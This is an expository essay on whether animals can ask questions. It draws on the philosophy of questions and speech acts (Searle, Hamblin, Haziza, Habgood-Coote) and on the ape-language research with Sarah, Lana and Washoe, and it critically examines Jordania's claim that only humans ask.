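# Can animals ask questions? What asking presupposes about another mind, and the evidence from animal communication

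## What counts as a question

Asking a question, in the ordinary sense, means trying to get information from someone else. People do this from early childhood. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, dispute whether any other animal does it, as do philosophers of language and mind.

Much of the dispute concerns apes to whom researchers taught signs or symbols. Sarah, a chimpanzee at the University of California at Santa Barbara, learned to use about 130 pieces of coloured plastic as words, which she stuck to a magnetic board. One piece served as a question mark. *Teaching Language to an Ape* (Premack and Premack, 1972) describes how a trainer would put this piece between two cups, and Sarah had to replace it with the piece for "same". If the two objects were unlike, she had to use the piece for "different". Later she answered questions about colours and about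 whether two written sentences meant the same. But in 1983 the Premacks wrote that Sarah had never asked a question herself. She never delayed a departing trainer, for instance, by asking where the trainer was going or when she would be back. The philosopher John Holbo quotes the passage in a blog post, *Distributed Disconfirmation* (2016), alongside the musicologist Joseph Jordania's much broader claim that no ape has ever asked a question.

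Holbo found this odd, because an animal that can use a tool to get ants out of a hole might be expected to try to get information out of another animal. But it is hard to say whether apes ask questions without first saying what would count as one. For example, a cat may stand over its empty food bowl, look at its owner and meow. The meow could mean "give me food", "I am hungry" or "where is the food?", and Holbo points out that an observer can write it down in any of these ways.

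### Sentence, content and act

The English word "question" has three senses, which *Why we need a question semantics* (Ciardelli, 2021) illustrates with everyday remarks. It can mean a kind of sentence, the interrogative, as in the remark that questions in English need a special word order. It can mean the content, the thing at issue, as when someone says that the main question is whether a project is safe. It can also mean the act of asking, as when someone says that her question caught them by surprise.

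A cat has no sentences, so it has no interrogatives. The chimpanzee Sarah had something close to them, because the plastic words she was taught included a question mark. Jordania reports that she sometimes took the trainers' plastic words, repeated the questions they had put to her and then repeated her own answers. If that is accurate, she could produce an interrogative without asking anyone a question.

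Content needs a little more machinery. A common approach in the philosophy of language, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* traces to work by Charles Hamblin in 1973, identifies the content of a question with the set of its possible answers. For "Is it raining?" that set has two members:

{it is raining, it is not raining}

The question "Is it raining?" can be represented as a set of two possible answers, "It is raining" and "It is not raining." Each is a proposition, which can be true or false, and only one of them is true at any given place and time. "I don't know" is a good reply, but it does not belong to the set. A later version, by Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, puts the same idea in terms of possibilities. Let *W* be the set of all the ways the world might be, and *R* the part of *W* in which it is raining. The content of the question is then {*R*, *W*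 ∖ *R*}, which divides *W* into two parts that do not overlap and together cover all of it. Answering the question means saying which part contains the actual world.

"Where is the food?" works the same way but has more possible answers: the food is in the cupboard, the food is in the fridge, the food is still in the car. It also presupposes that there is food somewhere. An owner who replies that there is none left corrects that presupposition without answering the question. Replying that the meeting never took place does the same to "Was there a quorum at the meeting?"

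A cat's meow might mean "I am hungry," "Give me food" or "Where is the food?" The first states a single proposition, and the second requests a single outcome. Only the third raises several possibilities and calls for someone to choose among them. So if the cat is asking where the food is, something in the cat must correspond to those possibilities, but a meow has no parts from which an observer could identify them.

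A question's content can also be present when nobody is asking anything. One person may know where the food is while another wonders where it is. Ciardelli gives the example of an Italian sentence beginning with *chissà*, which a speaker can use to wonder aloud who stole the jewels without asking anyone. It is suitable when the speaker assumes that nobody present can answer. A cat might likewise wonder where its food had gone without asking anyone, so evidence that an animal is curious does not by itself show that it asks questions.

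The argument about animals is mostly about the act of asking. The philosopher John Searle classed asking as a kind of requesting, and Lennart Åqvist described it as a command to the hearer to bring it about that the speaker knows the answer. Flamini (2026) builds on Searle in *On asking*, arguing that an interrogative utterance is a real question only if it aims to get an answer from the addressee, the individual to whom the speaker directs it. On all these accounts, asking is something one individual does to another to get a particular kind of response.

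### Asking for food and asking about food

Holbo separates "asking to do" from "asking to tell". He thinks cats ask people to do things all the time but never ask to be told anything. An action request is a signal meant to get another individual to do something, such as hand over food, and an information request is one meant to get another individual to tell or show the signaller something. Telling is also an action, which is why Searle could treat asking a question as a special case of requesting. The two requests differ in what satisfies them. Food in the bowl satisfies the action request even if the cat never learns where the food came from, while an information request is satisfied once the cat knows that the food is in the cupboard, even if the bowl is still empty.

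In practice, requests for information and requests for action overlap. Daniel Lindquist, replying to Holbo, gave the example of a small child who asks "Where's momma?" Sometimes it is enough to tell the child where she is, but at other times the child wants momma herself, and any other reply only delays things.

The same problem is harder to resolve with the cat, because it cannot explain afterwards what it meant. Suppose the owner points to the cupboard, and the cat trots over to it and falls silent. The cat may have wanted to know where the food was, or it may only have wanted to eat and gone where that was likely to happen. If the owner fills the bowl instead, either cat would have reason to stop meowing. Feeding is also the usual response if the meow means "I am hungry". The sound, the setting and the usual result are the same on all three readings, so an observer cannot tell from the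 signal alone which is right. The observer would need to know something more, such as whether the cat still meows in the same way when it has just seen where the food is.

Trained symbols make it easier to tell a request for information from a request for action. The chimpanzee Sarah could already request actions by writing, for example, "Mary give apple Sarah". The Premacks suggested that a chimpanzee that had learned the interrogative might ask a question if its food, which arrived every day at a fixed time and place, was missing one day. In Sarah's system, it might write "My food is ?" This would be much better evidence of an information request than a meow, because the animal could have written "give" and did not. It would still not be conclusive, since the chimpanzee might have learned that this string also makes people bring food. The Premacks never put Sarah in such a situation, because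 for their purposes it was easier to teach her to answer questions.

A question mark doesn't prove that an utterance is a question, either. The one possible exception that Jordania discusses is Lana, a chimpanzee in Duane Rumbaugh's research in the 1970s, who produced the string "?You move food into room" when her food machine was out of order. This could be a question about whether somebody is going to move the food, but it could equally be a request to move it, just as "Will you shut the door?" is usually a request.

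### Tests, rhetoric and permission

People use interrogatives for many purposes besides finding things out. A teacher who asks how the Cold War ended normally knows the answer and wants to see whether the pupil does. Someone who answers an offer of beer with "Is the Pope Catholic?" is saying yes. In *Questioning and Addressee Knowledge*, Haziza distinguishes such cases from inquiry questioning, in which a speaker is inquiring into a question and asks it to try to settle it. The definition is strict enough to exclude a detective who asks every suspect "Who stole the cake?", because she is inquiring into the theft but does not expect any one suspect's reply to settle it. Haziza, who also defends a rule that one should ask only people who know the answer, nonetheless thinks inquiry questioning is the most ordinary kind. It is also the kind people mean when they wonder whether animals ask questions.

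Flamini, by contrast, holds that an exam question can be perfectly sincere, for example when the teacher wants the pupil to start wondering about the answer. He may well be right about teachers, but exam questions matter for apes because they made up so much of what the apes saw. Sarah's trainers, for example, already knew whether the two cups matched. A chimpanzee that copied them faithfully would learn to set tests, and its copying would look roughly like repeating a trainer's question and then its own answer. This would show some grasp of the form of a question, but no sign of wanting to find anything out.

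Requests for permission also need to be set aside. One of Holbo's readers suggested that sheepdogs ask their owners whether to herd an animal or bite it. Perhaps they do ask for something. But a shepherd who whistles "herd" is giving an instruction, and the dog is supposed to herd because of the whistle, whereas the owner who points to the cupboard passes on a fact that was already true.

### Searching and watching

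The philosopher Lani Watson defines a question more broadly, as any information-seeking act, in *What is a Question?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine. She bases this partly on a survey, with more than 5,500 responses, about whether various scenes from a schoolteacher's day contain a question. When the teacher asks her colleagues how many countries there are, 95% say yes. When she silently looks up and down an unfamiliar road before crossing, 66% say yes. Only 38%, according to Flamini's figures, find a question in the scene where she mutters "how are you" to a colleague she dislikes.

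These results show that the everyday word has a flexible meaning. If Watson's definition is right, however, the puzzle about apes disappears, because every animal that looks before it moves has asked a question. Flamini reads the road scene differently. On his reading, the respondents recognise that the teacher has a question in mind but has not put it to anyone. The puzzle depends on this distinction between having a question and asking it. A cat sniffing round the kitchen for its food may be wondering something, but it is not asking for anything.

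Other animals can be a source of information without being asked, too. If the owner glances at the cupboard and the cat follows the glance, the cat has learned something from her. Holbo counts gaze following as a marginal case of questioning at best, though he grants that it serves some of the same function, since one purpose of a pack member's gaze may be to direct the gaze of the others. But gaze following lacks a signal from the learner, since the cat did nothing to prompt the glance. Similarly, bees dance to tell other bees where flowers are, but Holbo knew of no bee that dances to get another bee to dance.

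### Minds, one's own and other people's

When a person asks where the food is, we naturally assume she thinks that she does not know and that the other person might. The capacity to recognize one's own ignorance is called metacognition, and the capacity to attribute knowledge to others is called theory of mind.

Theory of mind, which many psychologists call mindreading, is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as knowledge, desire and belief, to others. A cat that thinks *she knows where the food is* is using it. Metacognition is the monitoring or representing of one's own mental states, as in the thought *I don't know where the food is*. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, insist that a metacognitive process must be about another mental process, not merely control it. Attention, for instance, controls perception, but nobody thinks it is metacognition.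 They contrast the thought *the left-hand line is longer*, which is about a line, with *I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer*, which is about the thinker. A cat can notice that its bowl is empty without having any thought about its own mental states.

Accounts of animal questions disagree mainly about whether asking requires either capacity. Jordania holds that only humans ask, because asking means treating another individual's mind as a source of information, and no other animal does so. Others hold that some trained animals have asked questions. The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner, who taught the chimpanzee Washoe to sign, listed "spontaneous comments and questions" among her uses of signs in a 1974 film text, which appears in Friends of Washoe's bibliography *R. Allen and Beatrix T. Gardner*. A third view, which draws on Carruthers and Williams's account of curiosity,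 holds that questioning starts from a state whose content is simply *where the food is*, and that an animal can be in that state without thinking about what it or anyone else knows.

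## What asking takes for granted about the person asked

A tourist who asks a stranger what time the bus comes seems to assume that the stranger knows. If nobody can ask without making such an assumption, an animal without theory of mind cannot ask anything. This argument depends on an account of asking on which askers really do make the assumption. It also depends on the separate claim that the assumption is a thought in the asker's head.

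### The standard account

Many philosophers accept at least part of what Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, calls the default view of asking. On this view, a speaker who asks a question expresses curiosity (or a similar state such as wondering) about it, aims to get an answer, and directs the hearer to supply one. The tourist at the bus stop does all three.

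Philosophers disagree about which part of asking matters most. For those who define speech acts by the speaker's intentions, it is the speaker's aim. Functionalists instead define asking by its function, which is to draw out what the hearer knows. An animal could meet the functionalist definition most easily, because a signal can have a function that the signaller never thinks about. For example, a firefly's flash attracts mates whether or not the firefly knows that it does.

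Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) sets out conditions for a real question. The speaker must not know the answer, and it must not be obvious to both parties that the hearer will volunteer it. The speaker must also want the information, and her utterance must count as an attempt to get it from the hearer. On Flamini's reading of Searle, the attempt is what makes the utterance a question, while wanting the information makes it sincere. Someone who asks about a colleague's holiday without caring about the reply has therefore still asked a question, though insincerely, as long as she was trying to get a reply.

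All of these conditions could hold even if the hearer did not know the answer. *Expanding Searle's analysis of interrogative speech acts* (Nielsen, 2020) adds the condition that someone who asks an ordinary question expects the hearer to have the information. Nielsen adds it to account for remarks like "Did you hear the terrible news?", where the speaker hopes the hearer has not heard the news so that she can tell it. Nielsen distinguishes this expectation from expecting a reply, since "I don't know" is also a reply. An animal might likewise expect a person to respond to its signal without having any expectation about what the person knows.

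Åqvist's idea that a question is a command to make the speaker know the answer has a formal version, which the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka developed further. Wiśniewski (2015), in *Semantics of Questions*, sets their wordings side by side. Åqvist's paraphrase begins "Let it be the case that I know", and Hintikka's begins "Bring it about that I know". "Is it raining?" therefore becomes "Bring it about that I know whether it is raining." Let *p* be the proposition that it is raining, let K mean "I know that", and let the exclamation mark mean "bring it about that". To know whether *p* is either to know that *p* or to know that not-*p*, so the question is:

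! (K *p* ∨ K ¬*p*)

"Where is the food?" takes more work, because it has many possible answers. On Hintikka's analysis the asker wants the following to become true, where *x* and *y* stand for places:

∃*x* (the food is in *x* ∧ ∃*y* (*y* = *x* ∧ K (the food is in *y*)))

In words, the food is in some place, and the asker knows of that place that the food is there. The *y* = *x* part requires that she can identify the place, so "In the pantry" is a complete answer only for someone who knows which room the pantry is.

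Each K stands for the asker's knowledge, and neither formula has a term for the addressee's knowledge. This fits the view in Åqvist's *On the analysis and logic of questions* (1972) that the purpose of questions is to increase the questioner's knowledge. The addressee only has to bring it about that the asker knows, and can do so without knowing the answer. For example, an owner who didn't know where the food was could open every cupboard while the cat watched.

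The K need not mean that the asker thinks about her own lack of knowledge. The formula describes the outcome that would satisfy her, and an outcome can satisfy an animal that has never thought of it in those terms. A thirsty dog restores the balance of salt and water in its blood by drinking, without needing any idea of salt. Curiosity may work in the same way, if its content is simply a question such as where the food is.

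Groenendijk and Stokhof also object to the paraphrase, because it makes the speaker's ignorance part of what an interrogative means. A teacher who knows the answer can use the same sentence in an exam, and its meaning doesn't seem to change. They allow that ignorance might be a precondition for using interrogatives properly, which would make it a rule about when to ask rather than part of the meaning.

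### Lost keys and late meetings

The best-known rule of this kind is the speaker-ignorance norm, under which one should ask a question only if one does not know the answer. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb and others have defended it. Haziza adds the addressee-knowledge norm, under which one should ask someone a question only if that person knows the answer. He applies both norms only to inquiry questioning, where a speaker tries to settle a question by asking it, so a quizmaster breaks neither.

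His evidence consists largely of remarks that sound wrong. Ann is at work and has lost her keys, and she has no reason to think that anyone else knows where they are. If she asks her co-worker Bob "Where are my keys?", he can fairly reply "Why would I know where they are?" If she instead asks "Have you seen my keys?", it would be odd for him to reply "Why would I know if I have seen them?", because people generally know what they have seen. If he says that he has seen them, nobody would object to Ann then asking where they are. By then her view of what Bob knows has changed, but she still doesn't know where the keys are, so the speaker-ignorance norm cannot explain why the same question is awkward at first and fine later.

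Follow-up questions illustrate both norms. Suppose Ann asks Bob whether the meeting is today, and after his reply she asks, "So when is it?" If he said no, her question is natural, since he probably knows the right day. If he said yes, it is absurd, because Ann now knows the answer. It is just as absurd if he said "I don't know", because someone who doesn't know whether the meeting is today can't know when it is. Haziza explains the first absurdity by the speaker-ignorance norm and the second by the addressee-knowledge norm.

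Both norms also show up within single sentences. "I know whether Ann is coming, but is she coming?" sounds incoherent, and so does "You don't know whether Ann is coming, but is she coming?" Yet "You don't know whether Ann is coming, but do you think she is?" is fine, and so is asking about Bob instead, so the strangeness of telling people what they don't know can't fully explain why the second sentence is bad. Haziza concludes that a speaker who asks a question implies that the addressee knows the answer, which the speaker of the second sentence has just denied.

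He concedes that a weaker norm, which forbids asking people only when you know that they don't know, would explain this sentence equally well. The difference matters for animals, because an asker can follow the weaker norm just by avoiding those who have shown themselves to be ignorant. Since both norms explain the sentence, Haziza's case for the stronger one rests more on the lost keys, where Ann does not know that Bob is ignorant, and on hedging. English speakers can say "Is it, do you think, raining?" but not "Is it, do you know, raining?" He takes this to mean that a plain question already calls for knowledge, so "do you think" lowers the demand, while "do you know" would leave it unchanged. The same is true of assertions, where "It is, I think, raining" is fine but "It is, I know, raining" is not.

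Haziza also offers a reason for this norm. He thinks inquiry aims at knowledge. If we can get knowledge from another person's answer only when that person has it, then asking someone who doesn't know is the wrong way to inquire. He notes that some philosophers reject that condition and hold that people can sometimes pass on knowledge they don't have.

### Asking people who don't know yet

The addressee-knowledge norm has obvious counterexamples. In one, Ann's phone is dead, so she asks Bob, who has his with him, what time it is. Bob doesn't know until he looks, and Ann knows this. Haziza replies that Ann treats Bob as someone who knows, because he will know in a few seconds. Bob joins in the same pretence if he says "yes" before looking when someone asks whether he knows the time. It would also still be odd for Ann to say "You don't know what time it is, but what time is it?"

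This reply may save the norm, but it weakens any argument that uses the norm to show that asking requires theory of mind. If Bob counts as knowing the time because he has a phone, Ann only needs to recognise that he can produce the answer. A cat might pick out people who can help it on much the same basis.

People also ask those who merely might know. Haziza grants this, but thinks an indirect question is more appropriate in such cases. Even if Ann suspects that Bob has seen her keys, "Do you know where my keys are?" is better than "Where are my keys?" In another example, Ann knows that two of her three friends who applied to a company got offers. When she meets one of the three, she should be two-thirds confident that he has an offer, yet it would be odd to ask him straight away what the salary is like. Haziza infers that confidence is not enough and that she has to believe outright that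 he knows. The question would be odd, but perhaps simply because it would hurt a friend who didn't get an offer.

In another case, a customer at a repair shop asks a man in uniform why her radiator isn't heating up. He turns out to be an apprentice and fetches his boss. Haziza considers her question a sensible way of finding out, since any employee will either know or find someone who does, but he doubts that it is fully proper as an inquiry question. The distinction between sensible and proper is clearest with a liar. If Bob lies whenever anyone asks him about the lottery, Ann can ask him whether Carl won and learn from his "no" that Carl did. Her method works, even though she knows his answer will be false.

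Haziza thinks good sense can't explain all the evidence without a norm. People take the trouble to say "Do you know…?" before asking their question. If finding out were all that mattered, they would always ask directly, since anyone who doesn't know can say so. Politeness might explain some of the evidence, because a direct question can embarrass someone who has no answer, but it doesn't obviously explain "Is it, do you know, raining?"

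Animals have no equivalent of "Do you know…?" Nearly all of Haziza's evidence consists of contrasts between English sentences, and an animal with a single call cannot produce such contrasts. It can only choose whether to call and whom to approach. It may also have little reason to choose carefully. A meow takes almost no effort, so a cat that wanted to know where its food was could sensibly try everyone in the house.

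### Mali, the Fourth of July and the calculus of variations

Habgood-Coote accepts that the default view fits the tourist, but argues that it fails for many other people who ask questions. At the end of a geography lesson, a teacher asks her class what the capital of Mali is. She isn't curious or trying to learn the answer. If the pupils reply "We don't know, Miss. What is the capital of Mali?", they are admitting defeat, not catching her out for pretending not to know.

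In 1852 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass asked a meeting in Rochester, New York, "What, to the American slave, is your 4th of July?" He then answered it himself. He was not directing the audience to answer, since they could fairly have shushed anyone who called out a reply. If anything, he had committed himself to answering, and would have let them down if he had finished the speech without doing so.

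In a lecture in Paris in 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert listed ten unsolved problems, including whether the solutions of regular problems in the calculus of variations are always analytic. He wanted to know the answer and hoped that mathematicians would work it out, but he did not expect anyone in the hall to tell him. Similarly, two people who each know some of the departments of France might ask each other for the full list and assemble it from what each remembers.

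One defence of the default view treats such cases as exceptions. Farkas, in *Canonical and non-canonical speech acts*, holds that quiz questions and rhetorical questions arise when the context overrides the usual assumptions. Habgood-Coote answers that we report these cases with the ordinary verb "asked", as when we say that the teacher asked what the capital of Mali is, or that Douglass asked what the Fourth of July means to the slave. It is much more awkward to say that someone "asked" whether the Pope is a Catholic when she was only accepting the offer of a beer.

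His own theory is that to ask a question is to propose a shared intention to answer it. The hearer, the speaker or both together may be the ones who are supposed to answer. What the speaker takes for granted then varies with the kind of asking:

| Kind of asking | Who is supposed to answer | What the speaker takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (the tourist) | The hearer | The speaker doesn't know and the hearer does |
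| Teacher's (the capital of Mali) | The hearer | The speaker knows |
| Self-answered (Douglass) | The speaker | The speaker knows |
| Shared (Hilbert) | Both | Neither knows the complete answer |

People asking ordinary questions usually make both of the tourist's assumptions. Habgood-Coote supports this with a test. The tourist might break off and say "Wait a minute, I know the answer", or she might notice the stranger's suitcase and say "Wait a minute, you're a tourist too." Either way, she takes back something her question assumed. But neither assumption is necessary for all asking, and a speaker can ask even an ordinary-looking question when she already knows the answer. The philosopher Arianna Falbo points out that a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove may properly ask a colleague to confirm whether it is the left or the right.

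These examples give only limited support to the case that animals can ask questions, because the dispute about apes is mainly about ordinary asking. The other kinds of asking are not obviously easier, either. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, argues that someone who sets an exam question must have the answer and must not officially know whether the hearer has it. So if Sarah had really been quizzing her trainers when she repeated their questions, she would have been trying to find out what they knew, which takes more thought about other minds than asking where the food is.

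Hilbert's kind is more promising. A cat that got its owner to search the kitchen with it would not have to suppose that she knew where the food was. But on Habgood-Coote's theory, the cat would have to propose a shared intention, and it is hard to see how it could do that without some idea of its owner as an agent with aims.

### Keeping a norm without thinking about it

Even if Haziza is right that in ordinary asking one should ask only people who know, it doesn't follow that an asker has to think of the addressee as knowing. Haziza's own defence of the norm helps to show why.

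Haziza rejects the alternative norm that one should ask only people whom one *believes* to know, by analogy with the rule that one should serve alcohol only to people aged 21 or over. A bartender who tries to follow that rule will go by what she believes about her customers' ages, but the rule concerns their actual ages. If she serves a 20-year-old who looks 25, she has broken it, though she has a good excuse.

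The reverse can happen too. If the bartender works in a club where the doorman turns away everyone under 21, she can serve drinks all night without breaking the rule or thinking about anyone's age. A cat might be in the same position. If its owner always puts the food away herself, she always knows where it is, so the cat obeys the addressee-knowledge norm every time it approaches her, even if it has no notion of knowledge.

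Someone who thinks asking requires theory of mind can reply that this is mere luck. The bartender in the club complies with the norm but is not guided by it. Haziza says that people who are guided by his norm act on what they believe addressees know, and a belief about what somebody knows is theory of mind by definition. So the argument succeeds if an act counts as asking only when this norm guides it.

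Haziza does not supply that strong premise. He leaves open whether the addressee-knowledge norm is part of what makes an act a question, and whether asking has any such defining norms. His examples suggest that people can ignore the norm and still ask. When Ann demands to know where her keys are, she may be wrong to ask her puzzled co-worker, but she has still asked him a question.

People can also be guided by the norm without having explicit beliefs about it. *Epistemic Discourse* (2015) compares people's sense of how to talk about knowledge with their sense of grammar. Native speakers can tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one without necessarily knowing the rules they are using. Similarly, most people who notice something wrong with "You don't know whether Ann is coming, but is she coming?" have never heard of the addressee-knowledge norm.

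The comparison with grammar is limited, though. A speaker need not be able to state the norm, but to notice when someone breaks it, she has to keep track of who knows what, or at least of something that goes along with knowledge, such as who was in the kitchen when the food went into the cupboard. The argument about animals therefore depends on what an animal keeps track of when it decides whom to approach, and we can't work that out from the norm.

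### Five things an asker might need

There are at least five things that asking might require, and they run from the least demanding to the most:

1. The animal signals because signalling has brought useful responses in the past.
2. It treats some individuals, and not others, as sources of information.
3. It attributes to the addressee knowledge that it lacks itself.
4. It can attribute beliefs that may be false.
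5. It intends the addressee to recognise that it is making a request.

To see how these differ in practice, suppose Ann and Bob share a flat with a cat. Every day one of them hides the cat's food in one of two identical boxes. When the cat meows, they sometimes point to the right box, but they never open it for the cat.

If the cat meows only because meowing has worked, it should meow more when people respond by pointing, and gradually stop if they no longer do. It should not matter much who is in the room or what they have seen. The cat may also go on meowing after it has watched the food go into a box, since meowing has worked before and the cat has no cue that it no longer needs to. It can do all this without thinking about Ann or Bob. On the functionalist version of the default view, the meowing might still count as asking, provided that the cat keeps up the habit because of the information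 it gets. It therefore matters that nobody opens the box, since otherwise the meow could simply be an action request.

A cat that treats Ann as a source will go to her rather than Bob, perhaps because Ann has pointed correctly more often. The cat can learn from Ann's record that she is reliable without supposing that she knows anything, much as people rely on a railway timetable. The preference should build up over many days and change slowly. If Ann is out one afternoon while Bob hides the food, the cat will still go to Ann when she gets home.

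A cat that attributes knowledge should go to Bob that afternoon, even the first time this happens, before it could have learned that doing so works. The cat is in a state of egocentric ignorance, because it represents Bob as knowing which box has the food but doesn't know this itself. If it saw the food being hidden, it should usually go to neither person, although it might occasionally want to double-check, as the surgeon does. A cat that does all this might still be using a clue, such as which person was last near the boxes. It would be more impressive if both people had stood beside the boxes, one with her back turned, and the cat went to the one who had been looking. Haziza's norm could demand no more than this third requirement of an asker who follows it thoughtfully.

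Testing whether a cat understands false beliefs takes a more elaborate setup. Ann hides food in one of two boxes behind a screen, so the cat can't see which, and then leaves. Bob removes the screen and swaps the boxes while the cat watches. When Ann returns and the cat meows, she points to where she put the food, but the empty box is now there. A cat that understood her mistake would go straight to the other box. A cat that merely took her to be ignorant would have no reason to prefer either. A wrong answer is informative to someone who knows how it is wrong, which is also how Ann learned from Bob's lie who had won the lottery.

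An animal does not need to understand false beliefs to choose whom to ask. A person with a false belief about where the food is does not know where it is, so an animal that can tell who knows from who does not will already avoid asking her. Understanding false beliefs would mainly help it judge the answers.

The last requirement comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. So an asker wants the addressee to recognise that she wants an answer, and to answer for that reason. To ask Ann where the food is, the cat would have to want her to understand that it wants her to tell it.

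People can seek information without this kind of intention. Someone who wants to know what her neighbour pays in rent may remark that everyone in the building must be paying about 900 a month, hoping he will correct her. She relies on his knowledge and perhaps on his beliefs about her, but would rather he did not notice that she wanted to know. She is fishing, and most of us would say she has not asked him.

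A Gricean intention is correspondingly hard to detect in an animal's behaviour. The cat might wait until Ann was looking before it meowed, or change its signal if she misunderstood and opened the front door. These would be good signs, but a cat could also learn that meowing works better on people who are looking at it, and that when one signal fails another may succeed. It would be much stronger evidence if an animal asked openly when it had nothing to lose, but sought the same information indirectly when it had a reason to hide its interest.

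## The view that only humans ask questions

Sarah answered many questions and sometimes repeated her trainers' questions, but according to the Premacks she never asked one of her own. They compared her with a small child, who asks what something is, who is making the noise and when Daddy is coming home.

Some writers conclude from reports like this that only humans ask questions. They usually explain this by saying that other animals don't think of anyone else as knowing something they themselves don't. If they are right, a cat might go to Bob for food, but never for the reason that he had seen where the food went and Ann hadn't.

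When they taught Sarah the question mark, Premack and Premack treated a question as a sentence with a piece missing. A trainer might write "Red ? apple", and Sarah had to replace the question mark with the piece for "color of". In all the exercises they describe, the trainer put the question mark down and Sarah removed it. She could have learned from this that a question mark was a gap for her to fill, without learning that she could leave a gap for somebody else. She could hardly have asked anything during these exercises, because the trainer gave her only a few possible answers to choose from, and in some lessons on "if" and "then" only a single piece.

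### Jordania's survey

Jordania's book *Who Asked the First Question?* (2006) is mostly about the history of choral singing, but the pages Holbo quotes review the ape-language projects. Jordania found that the apes understood questions well. The chimpanzee Nim, for example, answered sensibly when his teachers asked what colour something was, and both he and Washoe had question words among their signs. But in the published conversations, according to Jordania, only the humans asked anything. When an ape started a conversation, it made either a remark, such as "Bird there", or a request, such as "Tickle me".

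He was more careful about the bonobos Kanzi and Panbanisha. He wrote that they did not seem able to ask questions either, and that Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, who studied them, and her co-authors did not seem to have claimed otherwise so far.

Jordania proposed from this that we are human because we recognise others as having minds as capable as our own, and use those minds as sources of information by asking questions. He did not think self-recognition makes us human, since chimpanzees and orangutans can recognise themselves in mirrors. In *Origins of human intelligence and language*, he calls the ability to ask questions the defining factor in the origins of both. He dates the idea to the end of 1996, when he was doing research in Melbourne's university libraries.

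Jordania thinks questions matter so much because they let people pool what they know. An animal that cannot ask has to find things out for itself or learn by watching others. Rational Faiths' *Questions make us human singing keeps us together* includes an extract that gives his reason for thinking that grammar is not the obstacle. A speaker can turn a single word into a question by raising its pitch, and Jordania says that babies do this while still babbling. If asking takes so little language, poor grammar does not explain why the apes failed to ask, and Jordania infers that they lack some cognitive ability.

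### How the claim spread

The claim changed as other writers took it up. Poliva (2017), in *From where to what*, uses it to introduce a theory of how speech evolved. He repeats the Premacks' report and Jordania's survey, but leaves out the Premacks' remark that they had never put Sarah in a situation that might prompt a question. He also gives a different explanation for why apes don't ask questions. He thinks that apes are curious about things in front of them, which is why they make remarks like "Bird there", and that humans later became curious about absent things as well. An ape could lack that second kind of curiosity and still understand that other individuals know things.

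Poliva also writes that nobody has reported a non-human primate asking questions. This is a stronger claim than Jordania's, since Jordania discusses a report about Lana. Poliva also overlooks the Gardners, who had listed questions among Washoe's uses of signs. A few lines later Poliva compares the calls that a separated mother and infant exchange to the question "Where are you?", a comparison that, if right, would mean non-human primates do ask questions.

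Max Bennett, in his book on the evolution of intelligence, suggests that humans may have evolved an instinct for asking about what goes on in other minds. He says that Kanzi and the other apes requested food and play but never asked even simple questions about others, whereas small children ask "Hungry?" before they can form sentences. But a question put to someone need not be about their mind. An ape with no interest in whether its trainer was hungry might still ask her where the food is.

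Scientific American's *Can Animals Acquire Language* (2024) makes the claim about every species: "No animal has yet asked anything." Its example is "Why?", which children ask by the age of three and which the author takes to show that they are aware of not knowing something. This explanation is about metacognition rather than theory of mind. "Why?" is also an unusually hard first question, and an animal that could not ask it might still be able to ask where its food was.

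Popular websites have made the claim sound more certain. Sunny Skyz's *Did You Know?* reports that Kanzi and Panbanisha have not so far demonstrated the ability to ask questions, but later states flatly that neither has ever asked one. The Rainforest Site's *Did You Know That Apes Have Never Asked A Question?* allows that apes might turn out to ask questions, but says that extensive research has yet to show it. Readers would wrongly suppose that all the researchers had looked hard for questions from apes. The Premacks, at least, had not, because they found it easier to teach Sarah to answer.

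### The argument in steps

Jordania's argument, extended to all animals, has five premises:

1. Language-trained apes had the means to ask questions.
2. They had reasons and opportunities to ask.
3. They never asked.
4. The best explanation is that they do not treat other individuals as sources of information.
5. If these apes do not, no other animal does.

It follows that only humans ask questions.

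Sarah's ability to communicate was more limited than her question mark suggests. *The Sarah project* (2009), a chapter on Premack's research, concludes that her accomplishments were probably no more like language than Lana's. If she had only learned to solve puzzles with plastic pieces, the question mark was part of the puzzle, and she had no particular reason to use it when she wanted to know something. Jordania could reply that asking doesn't require grammar, but then it doesn't require plastic words either, and we should look for questions in the calls and gestures apes already use.

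Jordania expected that animals as curious as apes would ask plenty of questions if they knew how. How strongly their silence suggests that they cannot ask depends on how likely they would be to ask if they could. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that Sarah could ask questions. If she could not, she would never ask. If she could, but spent her days answering, there might still have been a 90% chance that she would never ask. In that case, her silence raises the probability that she could not ask from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. If instead her life had been full of things to ask about, and there was only a 10% chance of her never asking, her silence would raise that probability to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

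These numbers are invented, but the Premacks' own account suggests that Sarah was closer to the first case. The best evidence for the second is that she never asked where her trainers were going when they left after each lesson, but she may not have been able to ask. The verbs that the Premacks illustrated in 1972 were "give", "take", "insert" and "wash", and none of these means going away or coming back.

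Sarah's trainers might also have missed a question. Early in her training, she had to put up the right word for a piece of fruit before she could eat it, and she got it wrong surprisingly often. The Premacks began to suspect that she was naming the fruit she would rather have. They tested her preferences, once with real fruit and once with only the words, and her choices were much the same. So at least some of her apparent mistakes were probably requests. If she had put up an unexpected word because she wanted to know something, that would have looked like a mistake too.

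Some testimony also suggests that apes did ask questions. Schoenemann's *Who, what, where, when, etc* (1994) describes a lecture in which Beatrix Gardner said that her chimpanzees often signed "that what?" about unfamiliar objects and stopped once they had an answer. If she was right, the third premise is false. Her report would still be compatible with Poliva's idea, since the objects were in front of the chimpanzees.

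The fifth premise is the weakest. Apes are our closest relatives, but it doesn't follow that they are the animals most likely to ask questions. Holbo distrusts the search for abilities unique to humans, joking that whenever people announce one, a grey parrot has already shown it the year before.

### Why an ape might not ask

Even if apes never ask questions, they might still recognise that others know things. They may not expect anyone to tell them, or they may have no wish to exchange information.

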